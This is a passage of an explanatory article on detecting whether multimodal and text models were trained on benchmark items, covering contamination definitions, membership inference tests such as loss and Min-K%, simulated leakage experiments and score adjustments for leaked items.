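# Detecting whether a multimodal model was trained on a benchmark: membership inference and contamination tests

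## What does it mean for a multimodal model to have seen a benchmark item?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with reference answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Its scores are informative only to the extent that the models did not see the questions during training. When a model's training data includes benchmark items, or parts of them, researchers call this contamination or leakage. Developers rarely publish all their training data, so an outsider who suspects contamination usually has to judge from the model's behavior. Membership inference means using that behavior to decide whether a given example was in the training data.

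Researchers designed most contamination tests for text-only models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 50 detection techniques for these models. A multimodal model takes images, audio or video together with text and answers in text. Its benchmark items therefore have several parts, which complicates testing because the parts can appear separately in the training data.

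*Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from RealWorldQA, a benchmark whose questions require looking at the picture. The item consists of a photograph of a road with a speed-limit sign, the question "What is the speed limit on this road?", three options (25, 35 and 45) and the reference answer, B.

### How the models are built and trained

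Most multimodal models join three parts, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). An encoder, already trained on images or sound, turns the input into a series of vectors. A connector, or projector, which can be a single linear map, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model, already trained on text, then takes the converted vectors and the text tokens (words or pieces of words) as one sequence and generates an answer. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one vector (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

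A few recent models drop the encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 projects raw image patches and 40-millisecond slices of sound directly into the language model, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team.

Training proceeds in stages, and each stage has its own data, so each offers a different way in for the road-sign item.

| Stage | Typical data | What could enter |
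| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder pretraining | Pictures paired with web text | The photograph, with whatever caption stood beside it |
| Text pretraining | Web pages, books, code | The question and options, perhaps with "B", but no photograph |
| Alignment of the connector | Captioned pictures, pictures of text | The photograph with a description, which may mention the sign |
| Multimodal pretraining | Web documents with their pictures, question-and-answer sets | Photograph, question and answer together |
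| Instruction tuning | Questions about pictures, with model answers | The complete item, in nearly the format of the test |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with checkable answers | The question as a task, the answer as the key for the reward |

The names and boundaries of the training stages vary. *V-GIFT* (2026) treats alignment followed by instruction tuning as the standard pipeline, while DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) counts four phases after the encoder and language model exist, the last two being preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material. They then trained all parts of the model on roughly a trillion tokens that included interleaved web documents and visual question answering, and moved to longer inputs before fine-tuning. Audio models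 can follow much the same order. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an adapter mainly on speech recognition and audio understanding, then training the whole model jointly, then extending the input length.

Benchmark items can enter training data without anyone intending to cheat. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open-source language models, lists three ways this happens: web pages quote benchmark items, synthetic data is built from benchmark problems, and public datasets include their evaluation splits. The models' developers searched their training documents for runs of eight tokens shared with any of 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected data source, 0.026% of documents matched, and the developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. That rate is low, but the search finds only near-verbatim text, so it would miss the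 road photograph. Contamination can be much higher in the late stages of training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning dataset for Olmo, an openly documented language model, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results.

The vision encoder's training data is easy to overlook. Developers often start with an encoder that someone else trained, as Qwen3-VL did with the published encoder SigLIP-2, and filtering their own corpus doesn't change which images that encoder was already trained on.

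### Which leaks count

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, write an item as a text input x, an image i and an answer y, and distinguish two forms of contamination. Contamination is unimodal if x, with or without y, appears in the text used to pretrain the language model, as would happen if that text included a forum post listing RealWorldQA questions and their answers. It is cross-modal if x and i, with or without y, appear together in the multimodal training data, as would happen if that data included a copy of the dataset with its photographs. Ravaut and colleagues separate leaks of the input alone from leaks of the input with its label, a distinction that applies within both of Song's categories.

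Neither definition covers the photograph by itself or with an unrelated caption, which is what encoder pretraining data is likely to contain. The road-sign item also shows that a unimodal leak may not help a model much. "What is the speed limit on this road?" fits thousands of photographs, so a model that has learned to reply "B" to that string can easily fail when the photograph changes.

To look for leaks in text pretraining, Song and colleagues tested the language models that several multimodal models are built on. They gave these models questions from MMStar, a benchmark that requires pictures, but left the pictures out and told the models to say "I don't know" when they did not know. LLaMA2-7B still answered 25.6% correctly and Yi-6B 3.4%. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark text had leaked into pretraining. The evidence is weaker than it looks, since guessing among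 four options would also give about 25%. For LLaMA2-7B, their interpretation therefore depends on the instruction having stopped the guessing, and they report a separate check of this.

A benchmark usually has a training split, published for people to train on, and a test split that supplies the score. Training on the test split is clearly contamination, but researchers differ on whether training on the training split counts too. Song and colleagues count it, whereas K2-Horizon's developers counted only test-split matches for two of their benchmarks. When Song and colleagues added 2,000 training items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, to a model's tuning data, its score on the test items rose from 61.4% to 64.3%. The model had learned from the benchmark's format and subject matter without seeing the test items. Its score fairly measures a model trained for this kind of test,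 but it can't be compared evenly with the score of a model that had no such training.

Some cases resist classification even when the training data are open to inspection.

- **The same photograph with a new question.** Suppose a training set asks what colour the car in the road photograph is. The pair of photograph and test question is absent, so by Song's definition nothing has leaked. *FineVision* (2025), a report on an open collection of training data, uses a stricter criterion: its developers compared their training images with the images of 66 public test sets, whatever the questions were. A reasonable middle position is to ask whether the training text gives the answer away. "A grey car" does not, and "a road with a 35 sign" does.
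- **A paraphrase.** "How fast may one drive here?" shares almost no words with the original. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a trial in which published filtering methods removed few of the known pairs of this sort, in text benchmarks. Ravaut and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to search by similarity of meaning and then ask a strong language model whether each match is too close.
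- **A near-duplicate picture.** The next frame from the same dashboard camera carries the same answer, while a similar road with a 45 sign does not. Software that measures visual similarity cannot be relied on to tell them apart. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compares test images with a corpus of 1.85 million medical pictures and flags extremely close neighbours. The flag goes up for scans of different patients taken from the same angle as readily as for true copies, so someone has to look at the pairs.

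### Exposure, memorization and a higher score

A model has been exposed to a benchmark item if the item was in its training data. Park and colleagues measure exposure as the number of copies in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes over it, so two copies and three passes give six. The model has memorized the item if it has retained that particular example, as opposed to learning a skill that carries over to new ones. Exposure, memorization and a raised test score are separate things, but people often infer each from the one before. Park and colleagues explicitly state the first link, that more exposure makes memorization more likely, as an assumption.

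Training on a benchmark item may leave no detectable trace in the model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* that pretraining data come from a huge pool and pass through the model only once, and that later fine-tuning can erase earlier traces. A single copy of the road-sign question among a trillion tokens may have no recoverable effect.

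Memorization need not raise the score. A model that can read a road sign answers correctly whether or not it remembers the photograph. A model that remembers the question but never saw the answer gains little, and one that has memorized a misprinted answer key loses a point. There is some evidence that exposure, at least, can be harmless. Ravaut and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 compared scores on test items that overlapped with the training data and items that did not, and found mostly small differences. However, the developers were checking their own models, and the two groups of items may have differed in difficulty. The Llama 3 team did find an effect on two benchmarks, and when other researchers pretrained GPT-2 from scratch with leaked test data, its scores clearly rose.

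A model can also score higher on test items it has never seen, as the model trained on ScienceQA's training split did.

### Membership inference as a test

Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in the database. Shokri and colleagues later did the same for the training data of image classifiers.

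The procedure is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the example is a non-member, meaning that it was not in the training data of the model under test. The tester computes a score from the model's behaviour and declares the example a member if the score crosses a threshold. A sensible threshold is one that few known non-members cross. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the example is a non-member.

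The simplest score is the loss. At each position a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training pushes up the probability of the token that actually comes next, the target token. For an answer of T tokens y₁ … y_T, given an image I and a question q, *ConvCue* (2026) writes the standard training loss as

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | I, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the average surprise per token. If the model gives the three tokens of some answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.34. With 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 it is 0.80. (Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is e raised to the loss: 1.41 and 2.23 in these cases.) Since training lowers the loss on members, a low loss hints at membership. It is only a hint, because a good model also predicts easy unseen text well, and Wu and Cao warn of false positives for that reason.

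As an example, suppose four members have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and five non-members have losses of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A lower loss counts as a higher membership score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 50%. Here the member has the lower loss in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 80%. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but someone who has to accuse a particular model must pick one. A test that flags items with losses below 0.65 catches three of the four members (a true-positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the five non-members (a false-positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 removes the false positive, but the test then catches only two of the four members.

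Papers therefore often also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5%. Even at 5%, false positives can outnumber true positives. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items had leaked, a test that caught 30% of them at that rate would flag 30 leaked items and 45 clean ones.

A tester's access to the model determines what they can compute. Ravaut and colleagues define white-box access as having the model's weights, grey-box access as seeing its token probabilities, and black-box access as seeing only its replies. Usage varies across the literature. Wu and Cao use "gray-box" for a tester who knows part of the training data and classify perplexity tests as black-box, so two papers that use the same label may make quite different assumptions about the tester.

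### A picture has no target tokens

In the loss formula, the image I appears only as a condition, to the right of the bar. The model predicts the answer given the image but never predicts the image itself, so no term in the sum measures how well the model has learned the image. Many models handle sound the same way. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes computing the loss for spoken input only on the model's written response. In *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the alignment and understanding stages also have no audio target, although a later stage trains the model to generate sound.

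How images are represented is a more basic obstacle than the choice of loss. Each text token comes from a finite list (about 262,000 entries for Gemma 4), so one can measure the probability the model gave to the correct token. An image usually enters the model as continuous vectors that match no entry in the list, so it has no equivalent probability. Li and colleagues therefore report perplexity at image positions as "N/A", even though they had token probabilities for several open models. Removing the encoder does not help, because the projected pixels have no entries in the list either.

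Some models are exceptions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trains a model on text with next-token prediction and on images with diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) trains models to predict the next visual token, which is also a continuous quantity. A tester with access to such a model's internals could in principle measure its error on the image itself.

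For the usual kind of model, evidence about a picture has to come from other outputs. Li and colleagues have the model describe the image and then examine the probabilities it assigns to that description, or they use measures that need no target, such as how spread out the model's predictions are. Neither approach cleanly isolates exposure to the picture. A low loss on "B" for the road-sign item could mean that the model was trained on the photograph with its question, that it was trained on the text alone, or that it can read a sign.

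Multiple-choice items make this worse, because the answer is a single letter and yields a single probability. Longer text seems to be much easier to detect. On text from the instruction tuning of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, Li and colleagues' perplexity test reached an AUC of 77.9% with 32 words and 98.8% with 64. The non-members were answers written by GPT-4, so a difference in style may account for part of this result. On 64-word passages from the pretraining of the underlying language model, the same test reached an AUC of only 50.5%.

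## How is leakage simulated, and how far does it raise a score?

Since developers don't disclose most training data, researchers who need a known case of contamination have to create one. They take an open model, add benchmark items to its training data, and compare the result with a model that had the same training without those items. The added items are known members of the training data, so researchers can use them to check a detection method. The comparison also shows how many points a given exposure adds to the benchmark score.

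The comparison model is trained without the planted items, but it may have been exposed to the benchmark earlier. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) plants questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in the further training of a text-only model that may already have been trained on SQuAD. The paper therefore claims to measure only the effect of the additional exposure. The same caution applies to LLaVA, because Song and colleagues found signs that its underlying language model had already been trained on benchmark text.

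### The choices behind a simulation

The stage at which leakage occurs matters because later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Park and colleagues judged repeated pretraining too expensive, so in most of their experiments they continued training finished models on the benchmark. Song and colleagues instead repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning with benchmark items mixed in early, in the middle or late. Both designs introduce the items near the end of the model's training, so little later training could overwrite what it learned from them.

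Park and colleagues measure exposure by the degree of contamination, which is the number of copies of an item multiplied by the number of passes over the dataset. If each benchmark item occurs once, the degree equals the number of passes. They saved their models after one, two and three passes because developers rarely fine-tune a multimodal model for longer. An earlier text-only experiment that they discuss used 36 passes.

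The definition leaves out paraphrases and the rest of the data, both of which turn out to matter. Only exact copies add to the degree, and a question seen once has degree 1 whether it appears among 1,500 others or 665,000.

Experimenters also choose what share of the benchmark to leak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* distinguishes this from the share of leaked items in the set a tester examines, which is easy to confuse with it. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked. A tester who examines 100 leaked and 100 unleaked items has a set that is half leaked, but the model was still trained on only a fifth of the benchmark. Varying the mix of items examined shows how well a detector works, while measuring how more leakage affects the model requires training another model.

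Researchers also choose which weights the training may change. Standard fine-tuning updates all the weights in the parts being trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds a learned correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. With the rank of 8 that Park and colleagues used, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 65,500 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

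Finally, the leaked items can be exact copies or altered versions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* plants four versions, each four times: the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, the same words in shuffled order, and the answer alone. Only 138 of 200 attempts at paraphrasing passed the paper's checks that the answer had survived and the wording had changed enough.

### Planted leakage in multimodal models

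Song and colleagues added 1,340 ScienceQA test items to the instruction-tuning data of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on those items rose from 61.4% to 71.5% when they came early, 69.4% in the middle and 70.2% late. With 1,340 questions and one training run per position, the differences of one or two points between positions could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that position matters. The rise of about nine points over the baseline is much larger than chance would explain.

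Part of that rise may not come from remembering particular items. The separate model that Song and colleagues tuned on 2,000 items from ScienceQA's training split, and no test items, reached 64.3%, so familiarity with the format and subject matter accounts for roughly a third of the gain.

The effect also appeared on captions. After Song and colleagues leaked 1,000 items from NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, the model filled in hidden words in those captions correctly about 38% of the time, up from 33%. LLaVA's ordinary tuning data already include the training captions from COCO, another captioning benchmark, so the team removed those captions and retrained the model. Accuracy on COCO's validation captions was 32.5% without the training captions and about 38% with them.

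Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on the benchmark alone, which is much heavier exposure. The two benchmarks were MMStar (1,500 questions) and RealWorldQA (765 questions). The scores below are for the original questions.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Training | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, MMStar | 37.8% | LoRA | 52.5% | 50.7% | 54.3% |
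| | | Standard | 41.8% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 62.0% | LoRA | 78.4% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| | | Standard | 89.9% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| LLaVA, RealWorldQA | 52.1% | LoRA | 62.7% | 70.0% | 79.6% |
| | | Standard | 56.4% | 64.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | 70.5% | LoRA | 79.3% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| | | Standard | 74.8% | 78.6% | 85.2% |

Every contaminated model beat its clean version. Three passes brought Qwen2-VL close to a perfect score on MMStar. The gains did not carry over when the same models were tested with altered pictures, as a later section discusses.

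The table doesn't establish that Qwen2-VL memorizes more readily than LLaVA, because the two models had very different amounts of training at the same degree of contamination. LLaVA processed 128 examples per weight update, so one pass over MMStar gave it about 12 updates. Qwen2-VL, in standard fine-tuning, processed 16 at a time and got about 94. The table also can't be used to rank LoRA against standard fine-tuning, since their learning rates differed by a factor of five or more.

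A more basic reason not to treat the numbers as typical is that Park and colleagues adjusted the learning rate "to ensure inflated performance". This makes sense for testing detectors, which requires contaminated models, but it made it very unlikely that the experiment would show no effect. The results therefore show how high leakage can push a score but give little evidence of how often it does so. The scores also cover only the 440 RealWorldQA questions and nearly 500 MMStar questions for which the researchers could produce a valid altered picture. Clean LLaVA scores 32.9% on all of MMStar, about five points lower than on this subset.

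The remaining experiments vary one choice at a time, at least roughly.

After a single LoRA pass, LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter version gained 23 points on RealWorldQA (from 51.1% to 74.3%), while the 7-billion version gained 11. This agrees with the usual finding that larger models memorize more.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and trained on the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. After three passes of LoRA training, LLaVA scored 59.1% on the original RealWorldQA questions, compared with 79.6% after training on exact copies. But on MMStar, paraphrases raised the score more than exact copies did, to 62.2% compared with 54.3%. Each paraphrased question still comes with its original photograph, which may be why rewording does so little to prevent inflated scores here.

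The researchers then combined MMStar and RealWorldQA with four other benchmarks, for a total of 11,280 items. MMStar made up only 13.3% of the mixture, yet LLaVA scored 85.3% on it after three LoRA passes, compared with 54.3% after training on MMStar alone. The score probably rose despite the dilution because the larger dataset meant about 88 updates per pass instead of 12. MMStar also draws its questions from earlier benchmarks, so the mixture may have contained some of its questions twice.

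**Mixing with ordinary training data.** The most realistic of these experiments had the smallest effect. Park and colleagues added RealWorldQA to a 665,000-example instruction mix and trained LLaVA on the mix for one pass. Its score fell from 52.1% to 51.8%, a difference of one question in 440. At the same degree of contamination, one pass over RealWorldQA alone had raised the score by 4 to 11 points. The leak still left some trace, since the contaminated model, unlike the clean one, scored lower on the altered pictures than on the originals.

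The flat result on RealWorldQA is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' result on ScienceQA. If they used LLaVA's usual tuning set of about 665,000 examples, their 1,340 leaked items were around 0.2% of the data, and the score rose by nine points. The leaked RealWorldQA questions were around 0.1% of the training data, and the score did not change. A twofold difference in share seems too small to explain this. ScienceQA questions may resemble one another more, so that each leaked item helps with others, whereas a question about a particular street photograph helps with little else. Neither paper tests this explanation. RealWorldQA also had only 440 questions, so an effect of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

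### A few exposures among billions of examples

Leakage in a real pretraining run might mean two or three copies of an item among billions of examples, followed by months of further training. None of the multimodal simulations comes close to this. In the most diluted one, about 1 training example in 870 was a benchmark item. If each item in a 1,500-item benchmark appeared three times among a billion examples, benchmark items would make up about 1 in 220,000.

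Simulations may overstate or understate how far real leakage raises a score. The effect should be weaker when leaked items make up a smaller share of the training data and more training follows. But the models in use today are far larger than 7 billion parameters, and larger models retain more from a single exposure. An item can also leak at several stages, for example first through a web page that quotes it and later through a tuning set.

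The closest evidence comes from text-only models pretrained from scratch. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near those of the clean models with 10 copies or fewer, but jumped at about 100 copies. For the largest model, 10 copies made up roughly 0.2% of the training text and 100 copies roughly 2%.

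A single copy lowered the loss on the test problems but did not raise the score. In almost all the models, the loss fell below the lowest level that clean training could reach, according to the researchers' extrapolation. Exposure can therefore be visible in a model's token probabilities well before it affects accuracy.

The flat scores at low doses may not carry over to stronger models. These models were too small to solve MATH problems, so recall could help them only if they reproduced a long solution nearly word for word. A more capable model might need only a hint. Multiple-choice benchmarks also require less recall, since remembering one letter is enough. Even at 1,000 copies, where the gains were large, raising the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing each token) from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40.

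A model can forget leaked questions if its training is long enough. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained text-only models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them benchmark questions up to 144 times. Even minor contamination raised scores when training followed the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Models trained for more than five times that length could forget even 144 exposures. Many current models train for that long, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training.

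A later replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), inserts questions from seven text benchmarks 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and again finds that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training. But at 144 repetitions, the effect was still statistically significant after five Chinchilla lengths of further training. It was also significant for the questions repeated 4 times but not for those repeated 12 or 36 times, which repetition alone can't explain. The paper's explanation is that the groups contained different questions and some groups were easier. The same problem affects any comparison between leaked and unleaked items, including in real models.

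Forgetting protects a score from leakage only if the leak came early in training, and fine-tuning comes late. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* estimates how much leakage a text-only model might be exposed to during fine-tuning. For MBPP, a set of programming tasks, it finds that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item, meaning the same problem in other words. It then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose even on MuSR items that had no duplicate in the data. The effect took time to appear, and in one comparison the clean and contaminated models were indistinguishable after five passes through the data. Part of the gap at ten passes arose because the clean model had got worse.

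Seeing benchmark examples a few times early in a long pretraining run probably adds little to a model's score, but seeing them as often during fine-tuning may add several points. For multimodal models, this is an inference from results on text-only models.

### LeakScale: the same task with and without exposure

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal questions by comparing each task with itself. The experiment is text-only and uses newly written database queries and Python functions. Each task has a gap with four possible values, such as a threshold of 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private registry links the task's key, an arbitrary label, to the correct value. Nothing in the task reveals this link, so a model that has not seen the registry entry can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

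Singh split each type of task into halves. For each model and each type of task, two LoRA adapters were trained on the registry entries for opposite halves. Each model thus has, for every task, one adapter that saw its entry and one that did not. The effect of exposure is the average, over all tasks, of

(accuracy with the adapter that saw the entry) − (accuracy with the other adapter)

If the exposed adapter answers a task correctly in 6 of 16 attempts and the other adapter in 4 of 16, that task contributes 12.5 percentage points. Task difficulty cancels out because both adapters attempt the same task, and the general effects of fine-tuning cancel out because both had the same amount of it.

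The full experiment covered 2,048 tasks and 589,824 answers.

| Model | Tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points |

All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Gains of 2.8 to 10.3 points remained when Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their fields.

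The design shows convincingly that exposure caused the gains, but their size is harder to interpret. Each registry entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats, so a model was trained on each fact 64 times in quick succession and still gained at most 11 of a possible 75 points. The gains were probably small partly because Singh ran the adapters at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, which in the usual sense of the term applies only that fraction of what they learned. A different scale would presumably have given different effects. As Singh notes, the results show the effect of a controlled amount of exposure after pretraining and do not estimate the average effect of natural leakage from the web.

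### Base models that write out the test

Researchers don't need to plant test items in some models, because these models produce evidence of leakage on their own. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four text-only base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. "Benchleaking" refers to test items entering training data. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model tends to continue the pattern with more questions, so the researchers checked whether those questions were other items from the same test set that hadn't appeared in the prompt.

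An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing were allowed, but paraphrases were not. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval (programming tasks), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). It once even copied the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and no complete item from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

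Such matches are much stronger evidence of exposure than a low loss, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a question, its options and its typing errors without having seen them in training. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model given one can compose the other. All four models "leaked" 12.6% to 14.4% of it, but the study does not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

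The absence of matches proves much less, because a model may have trained on an item and still fail to recite it under this particular prompt. The strict rule also misses some obvious cases. On HumanEval+, which uses the same questions as HumanEval with different reference solutions, ERNIE's measured leakage is 6.1%, although the model reproduced 98.8% of the questions.

### What a score is worth without the leaked items

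*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measures how much of a score depends on leaked items by counting each of them as wrong while keeping the total number of items the same. It calls the result the Anti-Hack score.

Suppose a model answers 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly, for a score of 80%. A contamination test finds that 100 items leaked, of which the model answered 95 correctly. That leaves 705 correct answers on the 900 unleaked items. Counting the leaked items as wrong lowers the score to 70.5% (705/1,000), while dropping them from the benchmark lowers it to 78.3% (705/900).

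What we would like to know is the score the model would have had without the leak. If it would have answered a share p of the 100 leaked items correctly anyway, that score is

(705 + 100p) / 1,000

The 70.5% figure is a pessimistic bound that assumes p = 0, meaning the model could have solved none of the leaked items by itself. The 78.3% figure assumes that the leaked items are as hard for the model as the others. That is often a more sensible guess, but it can be wrong in either direction, because old and widely copied questions may be easier than the rest, or people may share hard questions more. If the leak changed none of the answers, p is 0.95 and the score stays at 80%. Even the pessimistic figure can be too high if the test missed some leaked items, or if the leaked items helped the model with the others, as ScienceQA's training items did.

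Counting leaked problems as failures can give a very different score from dropping them. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems but reproduced 158 of them, so its Anti-Hack score, which counts those 158 as failures, is 3.7%. Dropping them would leave it with 100% on a test of six problems. Neither score is a good measure of its programming ability.

GPQA-Main is more informative because more of it remains. ERNIE's reported score there is 59.2%, and its Anti-Hack score is 32.8%. The study's figures imply that ERNIE answered 76% of the 155 leaked items correctly and 50% of the other 293. The other three models score between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole benchmark, so on this reading the leak accounts for ERNIE's entire lead. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives ERNIE 97% on the 73 items it did not reproduce, compared with a reported score of 98.6%, so the leak may have added almost nothing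 there.

Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, the adjustment reverses the ranking at the top.

| Base model | Reported average | Anti-Hack average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last, and MiMo from second to third. The small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3 are partly an artefact, because about a third of the points they lose come from WinoGrande matches, which the adjustment also sets to zero.

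The way leaked items are handled can change which model ranks higher. In the example above, suppose a rival model with no leaked items scores 76%. If the leaked items count as wrong for the first model, the rival wins, 76% to 70.5%. If they are dropped for the first model only, the first model wins, 78.3% to 76%. A fair comparison requires dropping the same 100 items for both models. If the rival got 50 of those right, it scores 710/900, or 78.9%, and wins narrowly.

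Reversals like ERNIE's may be uncommon. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranks 47 public text-only models on four benchmarks, with and without a control for contamination based on paraphrased questions, and finds a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed well-supported signs that one model had benefited more than the rest. The two studies are compatible, because scores rise together and the order stays the same if every model was trained on the same web pages, but the order changes when one model was trained on far more of the test than its rivals, as ERNIE apparently was. Even uniform leakage makes absolute scores misleading, for example to someone judging whether a model is reliable enough to use.

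### Refreshed benchmarks

Another way to estimate a score without leakage is to write new questions. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark about images. It derives a description of each task from the original benchmark and searches the web for suitable recent pictures. Its keyword searches accept only pictures uploaded within the past year. Language models then write a question, an answer and a plan for deriving the answer. Software tools carry out the plan on the picture, such as by detecting objects or reading text, and a model that is not given the picture derives an answer from their output. The system keeps the question only if the two answers match.

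One update produced about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30. People who checked samples found 96% of the answers correct. A 4% error rate is tolerable when comparing weak models but a problem when the best models differ by a point or two.

A new benchmark measures the same thing as the old one only if it is similar in content and difficulty. Liu and colleagues ranked six open models on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.83, the value that would result if three pairs of neighbours swapped places. With six models, this is weak evidence of agreement. A model that dropped may have seen the old questions or may simply have been worse at the new ones, and the comparison cannot distinguish the two.

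Which model writes the questions may also affect the results. Qwen3-VL scored 80.4% and ranked third on the version built with OpenAI's and Google's models, where Qwen2.5-VL ranked first. It scored 82.5% and ranked first when Liu and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark relying heavily on Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL.

They also tested for memorization by checking whether Qwen2.5-VL was more confident about original questions than about paraphrases of them. The average difference was 0.012 on MMBench and 0.006 on MMBench-Live, on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the smaller gap as a sign of weaker memorization. But the gap on MMBench-Live was also statistically significant, and Qwen2.5-VL cannot have memorized those questions, because it came out before the model that helped write them. At least part of the gap must have another cause, such as paraphrases that read less naturally than the originals.

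## What can a model's token probabilities reveal about an item it has seen?

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it. If some of that effect lasts through the rest of training, the model should assign the text higher probabilities than comparable text it was not trained on. The tests below measure this difference and require grey-box access. Researchers first developed them for text and later adapted them to images.

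### Perplexity, Min-K% and Min-K%++

A text's perplexity is e raised to the loss, so perplexity and loss rank texts identically. Both depend on how difficult the text is as well as on whether the model was trained on it, so a training text full of rare names may have a higher perplexity than a bland sentence that was not in the training data. Some testers therefore compare the perplexity with a measure of the text's difficulty, such as its size after zlib compression or its perplexity under another model.

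Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, took a different route. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains a few outlier words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. An average over all tokens hides these outliers, since most tokens in any text are easy. Their score, Min-K%, keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If S is the set of their positions,

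Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over i in S

and a higher value points to membership. Shi and colleagues settled on k = 20 after trying five values on held-out data.

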